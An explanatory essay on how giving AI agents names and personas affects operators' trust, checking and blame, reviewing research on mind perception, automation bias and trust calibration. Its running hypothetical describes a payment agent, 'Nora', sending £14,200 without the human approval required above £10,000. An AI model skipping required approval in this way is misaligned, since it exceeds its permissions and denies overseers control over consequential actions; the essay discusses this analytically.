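# How Anthropomorphizing AI Agents Affects Operators' Oversight and Blame

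## What anthropomorphism, oversight and blame mean here

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics, especially mental ones, to something that is not human. People have long done this to animals, ships and the weather, and now do it to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as editing files, sending messages or moving money. Companies that use agents often encourage it by giving them names and personalities, and some list them on the organisation chart. An agent usually has an operator, the person who directs it, reviews its work or can stop it. It is an open question whether operators do this job worse when the agent seems to have a mind, and whom they blame when it fails.

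Suppose a firm calls its invoice-paying agent Nora. Nora sends £14,200 to Harlow Print, but the invoice came from Harlow Paints. The firm's rules require a person to approve any payment above £10,000, and Nora sent this one without approval. The supervisor looks at the record and writes in the log that Nora "got careless".

That is a natural thing to write, and it may be harmless. People who call a jammed printer malicious still look for the stuck paper. But the supervisor could then make at least three mistakes, which are easy to confuse with one another.

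Calling Nora "careless" could lead the supervisor to treat the breach too leniently. Paying the wrong Harlow was a mistake in the work, but skipping the approval was a violation, an action that breaks an instruction, rule or permission. "Careless" makes both sound like the forgivable lapses of a tired clerk. The supervisor might also misjudge what Nora will do next. Carelessness in a person tends to pass, so the supervisor might expect Nora to do better on Monday. If the supplier search always lists Harlow Print first, and the agent always takes the first match, it will make the same mistake on Monday as it did on Friday. Finally, the supervisor might fix the wrong thing. People usually respond to carelessness with a reminder, and adding "take more care" to an agent's instructions is easy. That would leave the search unchanged. It would also leave the payment tool unchanged, and in this example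 the tool accepts any amount because the £10,000 limit is written only in those instructions.

So one can ask separately whether such talk makes operators excuse violations, misjudge reliability, or misdiagnose failures, and the answers may differ. A supervisor could forgive Nora and still find the fault in the search. Another could feel no warmth toward the agent, switch it off for good, and never learn about the fault.

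### What an operator decides

A good deal of oversight happens before the agent does anything. The operator sets a task and has to judge how much to spell out. Someone who pictures Nora as an experienced bookkeeper may leave out what any experienced bookkeeper would know, such as the fact that the firm deals with two Harlows. The operator, or the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to use), also grants permissions, judging how much damage the agent could do and how likely that is. They decide whether the agent may send money or only prepare payments for someone else to send, and whether to set that limit in the software or in a written request.

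The operator then reviews the agent's work. Nobody reads everything, so the operator chooses which outputs to open, and how closely to read them, based on where they think the agent tends to fail. To intervene by pausing or overruling the agent, the operator must judge that something is going wrong and be willing to act on that judgement. Afterwards, someone investigates and decides what kind of failure it was. That conclusion shapes the next task and the next set of permissions, so a mistake in the investigation carries over into both.

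Misunderstanding the agent can do harm at any of these steps, though probably more at some than at others. An operator who has given an agent too much authority can sometimes catch the error in review, but when the agent handles money, review may come too late.

### Seeing a mind

Nora's name is a design choice and the supervisor's remark is a judgment about the agent, but researchers have often confused the two. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, use "humanlikeness" for the features a designer gives a machine to mimic people, and "anthropomorphism" for the human qualities observers attribute to it. Either can occur without the other. A designer may add a face without leading anyone to see the machine as human, and people may attribute intentions to a machine that nobody meant to look human. When both occur, the same design can still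 lead to different attributions. In their example, a robot with eyes backs away when a person approaches, and one observer concludes that it is frightened while another concludes that it is politely making room. So even if the firm deleted the name "Nora", people might still call the agent careless.

People also attribute different kinds of mental capacity. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 completed online surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, an adult man and woman, a dog, a frog, God, a dead woman and a sociable robot, Kismet. Each survey covered a single question, such as which of the two characters is more able to feel pain. Across 18 mental capacities, the answers fell along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and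 other capacities to feel. Agency included self-control, memory, planning, communication, thought and morality. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

Agency and experience were linked to different moral judgements. When Gray and colleagues asked which character would more deserve punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). When they asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the answers correlated much more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). If this carries over to AI agents, an operator who credits Nora with planning and self-control should be readier to blame it, and one who credits it with feelings should be more reluctant to do anything that seems to hurt it. Calling Nora "careless" is mostly a remark about agency, since it faults memory and self-control, while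 "Nora feels terrible about this" would be a remark about experience.

That "if" matters because the correlations compare averages for 13 very different characters, only one of them a machine. Experience alone accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings, against 8% for agency. The correlations show how people rank a frog against a baby, which may not predict how one supervisor judges one piece of software. The terms are also easy to confuse, because an AI agent is an agent by virtue of what it does, while perceived agency is somebody's opinion of its capacity to think, plan and decide.

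*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three factors to explain why people make these attributions, and why they make them more on some occasions than others. The first is knowledge. People understand humans, especially themselves, better than anything else, and they use that knowledge when it comes easily to mind and seems to fit. The second, effectance motivation, is the wish to explain and predict what another agent does in order to deal with it effectively. The third is the desire for social contact, which should make lonely people anthropomorphize more.

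All three factors plausibly apply to Nora's supervisor. The agent writes in sentences and does what a clerk used to do, so it is easy to think of it as a person. The supervisor also has to predict what it will do, and may well work alone. Worryingly for investigations, the second factor may be strongest after an unexpected failure, because that is when people want an explanation. If the theory is right, the supervisor may be most inclined to explain the agent's behaviour in human terms just when looking for the cause. People also vary in how much they anthropomorphize. *Who Sees Human?* reports a measure of these stable individual differences, and people's scores predicted how much moral care they gave an agent, how much responsibility they assigned it and how much they trusted it. Two supervisors can therefore interpret the same log differently.

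In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues began a separate line of work, under the title "computers are social actors", on how people behave towards machines they know to be machines, rather than what they attribute to them. In the best-known experiment, from 1994, a desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. The students rated its performance either on that same computer or on an identical one in another room. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher ratings, 5.6 against 4.5, much as people are kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face. The computer had no face or voice and referred to itself as "this computer". Participants in this line of research denied being polite.

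Nass and colleagues considered the response automatic, and therefore distinct from anthropomorphism in the sense of a conscious belief. The distinction matters for oversight because a supervisor can sincerely say that Nora is only software and still soften a criticism of it. A survey of operators' beliefs could miss this behavior.

It is unclear whether this well-known effect still exists. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants, where the original comparison had about 20, and found the same average rating, 5.7, in both conditions. Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to a new technology until they are used to it. But Heyselaar concedes that people today may assume that all computers share their data, and so may have been polite in both conditions. The original effect may also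 have been much smaller than it appeared with only ten students per condition. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should still hold for chatbots and the large language models behind them, because these are new and give richer social cues than desktop computers could. This is reasonable, but the desktop experiments cannot confirm it.

### Explaining by design and explaining by intention

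The philosopher Daniel Dennett described two strategies for predicting what a thing will do, and both bear directly on the supervisor's log entry. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing works as its makers intended, and so can predict, without opening the case, that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as if it had beliefs and goals, and expects it to do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true. A programmer might predict a chess program's next move by working through its code, but a person playing against it does better to assume that it wants to win and has noticed the undefended queen.

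A person can take the intentional stance toward the chess program without believing that it has a mind. As Theriault and Young (2014) point out, people can think of a clock or a car as having its own agenda while understanding that real mental states might require something like a brain. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) presents Dennett's view as being that the stance is justified where it is the most effective way to predict and explain a system's activities. Describing an agent in intentional terms is therefore not a mistake in itself, but it can be more or less useful.

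An intentional explanation of Nora's case might be that Nora believed the invoice came from Harlow Print and wanted to clear the queue before the weekend. A design explanation would cite the agent's training, instructions, inputs, tools and permissions. In this case, the search listed Harlow Print first, the agent took the first match, and the payment tool had no limit. The claim about Nora's belief is a fair summary of the design explanation, but the claim about the weekend adds a motive that nobody has checked. Calling Nora "careless" is less informative than either explanation because it assigns a trait without identifying a belief or goal.

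The design stance is hard to apply to a language model because its developer trained it rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The developer often cannot predict from the training alone what the model will do in a new situation. A complete design explanation may therefore be unavailable, so talk of beliefs and goals is easier to justify for a language model than for an alarm clock.

### Trust, reliance and checking

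Research on automation distinguishes trusting an agent from relying on it. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent (a machine or a person) will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person stands to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the agent's output or skipping a check. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, because workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own ability also affect it. A supervisor with 300 payments to approve by five o'clock may approve them all unchecked without trusting Nora at all. An experiment in which people say they trust a friendly agent more therefore doesn't by itself show that they check it less.

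Whether more trust is better or worse depends on calibration, the match between a person's trust or reliance and how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. They add that good trust is specific, meaning that it distinguishes one function from another. The supervisor might be right to trust Nora to read the amount on an invoice but wrong to trust it to tell two suppliers apart, and a single judgement of Nora's character would obscure that difference.

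People miscalibrated their trust in machines long before machines had personas. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Automation bias and complacency both describe overreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated aid's suggestions over other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid raised no alarm. The supervisor would make an error of commission by approving Nora's proposal of Harlow Print with the Harlow Paints invoice open on the screen, and an error of omission by never opening the invoice because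 Nora flagged nothing. Complacency is insufficient monitoring of a system that the operator assumes is working. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and simple practice does not overcome it. Both problems affect experts as well as novices, and the review concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

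Both problems can occur without anyone attributing a mind to the machine, which sets a fairly demanding standard for the claim that anthropomorphism harms oversight. Operators of nameless autopilots also miss errors, so researchers must show that operators miss more errors when an agent is named and chatty than when the same agent is presented more plainly.

### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

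"Whose fault was it?" can mean several things, and the payment to Harlow Print has a different answer for each.

A cause is anything that made a difference to the outcome. Here the causes were the order of the search results, the agent's tendency to take the first match and the missing limit in the payment tool. Listing them doesn't criticise anyone. Blame is the further judgement that someone did wrong and deserves criticism, which normally depends on what they knew, what they intended and what they could have prevented. People reach that judgement through several psychological steps, and a machine that seems to plan and decide may look like something they can blame. Whoever left the limit out of the payment tool could also be blamed, but is less visible because the log doesn't name them.

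Accountability is the duty to explain what happened when someone entitled to ask does so, and to accept the consequences. It usually comes with a role, so the finance director may have to answer to the board for the lost £14,200 without having done anything blameworthy or even heard of Nora. Legal liability is narrower and more formal. It is an obligation, under the law or a contract, to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It can exist without blame, as when an employer must pay for harm that an employee did at work.

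These can fall on different parties. The supervisor who writes that Nora got careless has moved some blame onto the agent, at least in the log, but the director still has to answer to the board and the firm still owes Harlow Paints its money.

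## Which design choices make an agent seem to have a mind

Other people make most of the choices that affect how human Nora seems before Nora's supervisor reads a first message. The developer trains the model to write in a certain manner, and the firm gives it a name. The remaining cues come from the exchange itself, such as how quickly Nora answers and whether the answer reflects what the supervisor meant. It helps to sort the cues by who sets them, because that person can usually remove them. The firm can delete a name in a minute, but it can only instruct the model to be less chatty, and the model may follow that instruction unevenly.

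### What the developer sets

Fluent language is the most basic cue. For most of history only people produced it, and *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that, as a rule of thumb, people assume anything that answers fluently has a mind. This assumption led people astray long before current models. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, did little more than match patterns in what users typed, yet users credited it with understanding and empathy.

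The way a model is trained to talk also makes an agent seem more like it has a mind. "I checked the invoice" implies a self, and so might raise perceived agency. "I'm so sorry about that" implies a capacity for regret, which is closer to perceived experience. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) looked for 14 such behaviours in four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each. The four models behaved similarly. Only two of the behaviours, first-person pronouns and validation of the user, appeared in more than half of every model's messages. Most of the behaviours tended to first appear in the second turn or later, and once one had appeared, the next message was more likely to contain others. A firm that tests an agent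 only with single questions could therefore underestimate how human it will seem in longer use.

In an experiment with 1,101 people, participants' impressions matched what the automated count predicted, which supports the measure. But the researchers wrote their opening questions to draw out humanlike replies ("What was your favourite thing to do as a child?"), and conversations about friendship and life coaching produced the most, so an agent that pays invoices probably gives fewer such replies.

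An agent's wording can affect how much it seems to have a mind. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), people attributed more consciousness to text in which a model reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion, and less to text that stressed factual knowledge.

Many chatbots now also display some "thinking" before they answer. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people described a bad habit and a difficult feeling to a chatbot. For five seconds before each reply, one group saw a statement that the chatbot aimed to be empathetic and supportive, another saw a statement that it aimed to rely on expert knowledge, and a third saw nothing. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice for all three groups. The emotional statement raised rated warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 on a seven-point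 scale. The expert statement raised a score for "understanding and trust" from 62 to 72 out of 100, although three of the four questions behind that score are about whether the chatbot understood the user and only one is about trust. Rated competence did not change significantly.

The researchers had prompted a model to write the displayed text, a sentence or two about its values, so none of it was a record of how the chatbot reached its advice. One participant still said that the pause to think made the conversation feel "more real and human". This probably matters for operators who check an agent by reading its displayed thinking, since such text can change their impression without giving any information about the work.

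### What the deployer adds

The firm chooses the agent's name, job title and avatar. A name suggests an individual who stays the same from day to day. A job title leads people to expect certain knowledge, and a face prompts them to read it as they would a human face. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, ranks such cues by their likely strength, with first-person speech, a synthetic voice, a face and claims to understand as strong, names and personas as moderate, and apologies and humour as mild.

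The ranking is predicted from a theory, and the evidence for individual cues is thin. Macrine cites an experiment with 2,165 people in which a synthetic voice raised anthropomorphism scores and the perceived accuracy of a language model's information, while the effect of first-person pronouns on trust varied with the context. In another experiment, people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had a name, a gender and a voice. Because the vehicle had all three together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the name, though it is often taken as evidence about names. The voice may have caused most of the increase in trust.

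There is even less evidence on job titles. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites research in which people attributed more emotional capacity, but no more cognitive capacity, to social robots than to robots in economic roles. If that holds for software, the title "accounts clerk" should make Nora seem less able to feel than "companion" would, but no less able to think.

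How a firm describes an agent can also matter, even when the model stays the same. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Everyone then rated how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities. The companion group gave higher ratings than the others (2.76 against 2.40 on a seven-point scale), for both emotional and cognitive capacities. The difference remained when the researchers dropped the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so people drew conclusions that went beyond what they had heard.

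A humanlike appearance can also backfire. According to the "uncanny valley" hypothesis, people like a figure more as it becomes more humanlike, but find it eerie when it looks almost human. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviews 53 studies of whether this eeriness lowers trust. Many found that it does, and others found no effect. Most used still images or imagined scenarios, so they offer little guidance on whether a firm should put a smiling face next to Nora's messages.

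### What arises in the exchange

People also respond to the rhythm of a conversation. Macrine cites research in which infants too young to talk treated an object as an agent when it took turns in a conversation-like exchange. If the supervisor asks about "the Harlow thing" and Nora replies at once about the right invoice, Nora seems to have understood what the supervisor meant.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, asked users what they noticed, and answers of this kind were the most common. The 1,100 participants, from ten countries, each chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. All knew it was a chatbot, and it had been instructed not to claim human characteristics. Even so, about 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, 90% as intelligent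 and 75% as conscious. The average human-likeness rating was higher in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil (3.98 out of 5) than in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea (3.29).

The participants then described what had made the chatbot seem human or not human. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their perspective, 23% how fast it responded and 18% whether it seemed authentic. Only 9% mentioned intelligence and 5.5% empathy. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, morality, a soul or warmth.

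These percentages are rough. They include negative mentions, so a person who complained that the replies came too fast for a human counts under response speed. Two researchers who coded the same answers agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and a language model then coded the full set. But the gap between 32% and less than 0.5% is too wide for these problems to explain.

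In one half of the study, three quarters of the participants ticked "conscious" on a scale, but in the other half, almost nobody mentioned consciousness when answering in their own words. Perhaps many of them took "conscious" to mean something like "alert and responsive". Either way, a high score on such a scale is weak evidence that people believe they are talking to something that feels.

### More human, but no more trusted

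Those answers describe what people think influenced them, which may differ from what actually did. So in their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the cues directly. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, and randomly gave each person one of four versions of the same chatbot.

The versions differed in design and sociability. In the humanlike design, the chatbot had a name (Alex, or a local equivalent) and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. In the plain design, it had a robot emoji and answered quickly, neutrally and evenly. The sociable chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the unsociable one kept to facts and the task. Because the design condition combined features a deployer would set, such as the name,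 with features a user would notice in the exchange, such as timing, the experiment can't isolate the effect of a name.

The version with both humanlike design and sociability scored 0.386 points higher than the plainest version on the five-point scale of human-likeness (95% confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522). Either one alone added about half as much, 0.204 for design and 0.181 for sociability. Seven of the ten ratings rose, while ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly.

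The increase of 0.386 is modest, but the experiment compared a fairly humanlike chatbot with a more humanlike one, because the plain version was still GPT-4o, which is sociable by default. The increase was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, so the abstract's claim of a reliable increase "across all sampled countries" is too strong.

The team measured trust with survey questions and a game. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The experimenters tripled whatever the participant sent, and the chatbot determined how much to give back. Someone who sent all 100 points could end up with as many as 300 or with nothing. The participants knew that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points.

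People sent practically the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations). Further tests ruled out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations. Stated trust did not rise significantly overall either. But people wrote more messages to the most humanlike version, so they had not ignored the cues.

The averages may hide opposite reactions in different countries. In Brazil, stated trust rose with the humanlike cues. In Japan, it fell when the chatbot had the humanlike design without the sociability, and people also became less inclined to use it again or see it as a friend. The differences the team singles out in these two countries are in stated trust rather than in the points people sent. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects, and the team calls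 these comparisons exploratory.

The result is encouraging for people who oversee agents, but limited. Sending points to a self-interested partner requires trust in its generosity, while an overseer who approves one of Nora's payments has to trust that the payment is correct. A four-minute chat about cooking also gives people little reason to skip a check.

Three of the study's four authors are employees of Google, which sells conversational AI, and the first author did the work at Google Research. They declare that Google had no role in designing or conducting the study. A finding that humanlike design is less dangerous than critics fear is convenient for Google, but the team has published its data and code, so others can check it. The team wrote its analysis plan for the second experiment in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload problem.

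### Warmth and competence

If humanlike cues do little for trust, something else must drive it. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested warmth (friendliness and good intent) and competence (being capable and coherent), the two traits psychologists think matter most when people judge each other. The 115 participants, mostly young adults around a university, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence separately to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what the user feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling). Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

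| Change from minimal to maximal | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | no significant effect | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no significant effect |

Warmth, but not competence, made the chatbot seem more human. Trust depended far more on competence than on anything else. Nearly all of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels, so making a friendly agent friendlier may achieve very little. People who discussed relationships or lifestyle rated the chatbot as more human than people who discussed biology or history did (4.09 versus 3.32 in the warmth and competence group), but they did not trust it more.

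In their discussion, Kadambi and colleagues add that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human. But they found no significant interaction between the two traits, so that claim needs better support. This study also has ties to Google, through a grant and three co-authors.

Although the two experiments used different models, populations and measures of trust, both found that the cues that make an agent seem human are largely not the ones that make it seem dependable. Chen and colleagues similarly found that people who had watched the "tool" video attributed fewer mental capacities to language models than people who had watched the "companion" video, but trusted the models' outputs more (4.77 against 4.31). Renaming Nora "Payment Agent 3" may therefore do little to stop a supervisor from trusting it too much.

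The separation isn't complete. Warmth raised trust somewhat and made the chatbot seem slightly more competent. The synthetic voice in the experiment that Macrine cites made information seem more accurate.

Trust follows apparent competence, which is not entirely reassuring. Kadambi and colleagues' participants could see for themselves when an answer was poor, but Nora's payment to Harlow Print looked exactly like a correct payment. In such a case the supervisor has to rely on fluency, confidence and an air of expertise. The expert-sounding "thinking" in Cox and colleagues' experiment is a small example of how a developer could make an agent seem more expert without improving its work.

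### Whether knowing that it is a machine removes the response

Macrine argues that the impression of a mind won't fade once people understand what they are dealing with. According to this argument, only living bodies produced fluent, responsive communication throughout human evolution, so the brain came to treat it as near-certain evidence of an agent. Being told that a language model has no mind changes what a person will say about it, but not the faster, automatic inference that runs during the conversation. Freire and colleagues likewise suggest that people may respond to a machine as if it had a mind even when they know it is a machine.

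Macrine presents no new data but specifies what would count against the theory. It predicts that anthropomorphic responses will persist when people are corrected, grow as systems become more fluent, and vary independently of what people say they believe. To test the last prediction, Macrine proposes giving each person one of two systems built on the same model, one using only text and the other adding a voice and first-person speech. All participants are told, and confirm, that neither system has an inner life. If the theory is right, both groups will give the same answer when asked whether the system has a mind, but those who heard the voice will excuse its errors more readily, disclose more to it, and follow its advice differently.

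All participants in the experiments by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues and by Kadambi and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI, and humanlike cues still changed their ratings. The experiments can't show whether knowing this weakened the cues' effect, because they had no comparison group that was unaware of it.

Cox and colleagues' results also fit the theory. Their three groups did not differ in how strongly they believed that chatbots have feelings or intelligence, yet the group that saw emotional "thinking" found the chatbot warmer. But people can find a greeting card warm without automatically inferring that it has a mind, so warmth ratings can't show whether participants made that inference about the chatbot.

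Chen and colleagues ran a better test by trying to change people's beliefs. Their "machine" video explained how a language model generates text, but it did not lower people's ratings of mental capacities compared with watching no video. Ratings of emotional capacities could hardly fall, since their average was already below 2 on a scale that starts at 1. But the explanation also made no difference to ratings of cognitive capacities, which averaged above 4 and had plenty of room to fall.

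In a second experiment, 604 people watched the same videos or none, then answered factual questions with help from an invented system, "Theta", whose answers were sometimes wrong and sometimes contradicted themselves. Overall, people gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. When Theta contradicted itself, agreement fell to 62% on average, and to 57% among those who had watched the machine video. A short explanation seems to have made people a little more alert to one visible kind of fault. This is some evidence against the strongest version of Macrine's view, that teaching people about a system should barely affect how they treat it in the moment. But the test is imperfect, because the video had not changed what people said about the models' minds, and spotting a contradiction may have nothing to do with anthropomorphism.

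People's responses may also change over time. Between November 2024 and August 2025, average ratings of language models' cognitive capacities in Chen and colleagues' experiments fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while ratings of emotional capacities barely changed. Under Macrine's theory, cognitive ratings should have risen, because models improved over those months. The fall is only suggestive, because the two samples contained different people and the researchers screened them differently. But it is consistent with Heyselaar's suggestion that people stop responding socially to a technology once they are used to it.

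There seems to be good evidence that people respond to humanlike cues even when they know an agent is a machine, but not that explanations can never change how they behave. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) reports that the same person may perceive a mind in an AI in one context and deny it in another, and that indirect measures often differ from what people say outright.

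Macrine concludes that firms should change the interface instead of relying on warnings. Macrine expects users to anthropomorphize a model far less in a code-completion tool, which offers text without conversation, than in a chat window with a persona, even when the underlying model is the same. Warnings may even backfire when the agent itself delivers them. According to *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025), a system that says it is not human may still add to the impression of a mind, because the statement suggests that it can assess itself.

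It is unclear how far this research applies to Nora. Macrine limits the theory to conversational systems without lasting memory, tools or the ability to act. The experiments also involved people chatting or asking questions. A supervisor who mostly sees a queue of payments, each with a one-line note, gets far fewer cues than someone talking to a chatbot about a relationship. But that supervisor deals with Nora every day for months, and the longest of these experiments lasted less than an afternoon.

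## How seeing a mind affects trust and reliance

A persona can harm oversight only if it changes what the operator does, for example by leading Nora's supervisor to skip checks. But some payments aren't worth the time it takes to check them, so skipping a check isn't always a mistake. Judging that someone checks too little requires a standard for how much checking is enough.

### When a check is worth its cost

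A simple rule is to check an action when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance, as the operator sees it, that the action contains a harmful error, d is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss if the error goes through, and c is the cost of the check. The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average.

Suppose that 2% of an agent's actions contain a harmful error, each error that goes through costs $100, and a check catches 80% of errors and takes $1 of the operator's time. Each check then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $100 = $1.60, which is more than the check costs, so checking is worthwhile.

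Now suppose a likeable persona leads the operator to believe that only 1% of the agent's actions contain an error. A $1 check then seems to save only $0.80, so the operator stops checking. The real error rate is still 2%, or 20 errors in every 1,000 actions. Checking all 1,000 actions would cost $1,400, made up of $1,000 for the checks and $400 for the four errors that slipped through. Checking none costs $2,000, so the persona costs the firm $600 even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed.

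Operators can also miscalibrate by being too suspicious. Suppose an agent's real error rate is 1%, but its manner is so ingratiating that the operator believes the rate is 2% and checks everything. The checks cost $1,000 and the two errors they miss cost another $200, while not checking would have cost only $1,000. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance and under-reliance separately, using cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. Over-reliance is the fraction of the AI's wrong answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the fraction of its right answers that the person rejects. A persona that made people suspicious of everything would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

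Nobody does this calculation for every payment, but it shows that a change in trust matters only when it moves the operator's estimate of the error rate across a threshold, here 1.25%. An operator whose estimate falls from 10% to 5% trusts the agent much more but should still check every payment, whereas a fall from 1.3% to 1.2% is a tiny change after which the operator should stop checking. The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a check costs £1 and catches 80% of errors, a payment of £14,200 is worth checking at any error rate above about one in 11,000, so liking Nora could not plausibly justify skipping the check.

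Operators who know where the agent fails can also do much better than checking everything. Suppose 18 of the 20 errors occur in 200 payments to suppliers with similar names. Checking only those 200 costs $200, the errors missed during checking cost about $360, and the two errors elsewhere cost $200, for a total of $760. An operator who knows the exact overall error rate, but not where the errors are, can't get below $1,400. So a persona could do harm by giving the operator a less accurate idea of what the agent is bad at, even if it left overall trust unchanged.

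### A car called Iris

*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), the most often cited experiment on this subject, put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, another had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and a third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. In the plain self-driving car, the experimenter read out roughly the same script that Iris spoke. During the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit each participant's car in a practically unavoidable crash.

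Overall trust in Iris was about half a standard deviation higher than trust in the plain self-driving car (d = 0.48), but this score combined two kinds of measure with different results. The two self-driving groups did not differ significantly in their answers to questions about trust, such as how willing they were to give up control to the car. They differed clearly only in what the researchers called behavioural trust (d = 0.68), which combined the change in people's heart rate after the crash with how startled they looked on video. The researchers reasoned that people who trust a car stay calmer when something goes wrong.

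People may stay calm without relying on the car, since a pleasant voice may soothe them whatever they think of the steering. The two measures of calm were also only weakly related (r = 0.28). The researchers timed how long people looked away from the simulator, which is much closer to failing to monitor the car, but both self-driving groups did so less than 3% of the time, too little for a useful comparison. The car drove equally well with and without the name, so the experiment can't show that anyone trusted it too much. If people were too wary of the plain car, the Iris version may have brought their trust closer to the right level.

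The study also measured anthropomorphism more narrowly than the word suggests. Participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. These questions are mostly about perceived agency, and none is about emotion, pleasure or pain. Iris scored higher on this measure, and the scores statistically accounted for the link between the type of car and trust. So the study may mainly show that people trust a car more when they think it is smart.

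### Attitudes move more than behaviour

In a later meta-analysis, Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) combined 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants in total. According to *Talking body*, they found that humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect (by convention, around half a standard deviation), both overall and on how much people said they trusted the robot. *Talking body* also cites a meta-analysis of 108 samples and about 11,000 people, which included chatbots and other AI as well as robots and also found a positive effect on trust.

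These figures for trust describe attitudes. An older meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues, covering 25 studies from 1996 to 2005, analysed attitudes and behaviour separately. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) reports that, in this meta-analysis, giving an automated system a humanlike face explained about 2% of the variation in attitudes, such as stated trust and liking, and about 2% in behavioural measures, such as task performance. Making the face more realistic explained 1% of the variation in attitudes and had no corresponding effect on behaviour. Yee and colleagues worried that even these small effects might have arisen because participants did what they thought the experimenters wanted.

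The later studies that Carter and colleagues review had mixed results. Human features had no effect on behaviour when people operated a simulated bomb-disposal robot, a drone looking for potholes or an industrial robot. In an investment game, people preferred automated partners with more realistic faces but didn't entrust them with more money. A few studies found that human features lowered stated trust, including one in which people found an industrial robot's face distracting. Carter and colleagues conclude that the effect is inconsistent, often small, and usually limited to what people say.

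*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, also found mixed results. Several of the experiments it covers found that humanlike qualities had no effect on trust, or had one only under certain conditions. A study of people who already used a voice assistant found a clearer positive link: those who saw the assistant as more human also had more faith in its integrity. But that study didn't assign anyone an assistant, so people who trusted theirs may have just described it in warmer terms.

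Averages across countries may also mislead. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of research on why people adopt chatbots, found that anthropomorphism influenced trust more strongly in Eastern cultures and less strongly where individualism was higher. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, in which a humanlike design without sociability lowered stated trust in Japan.

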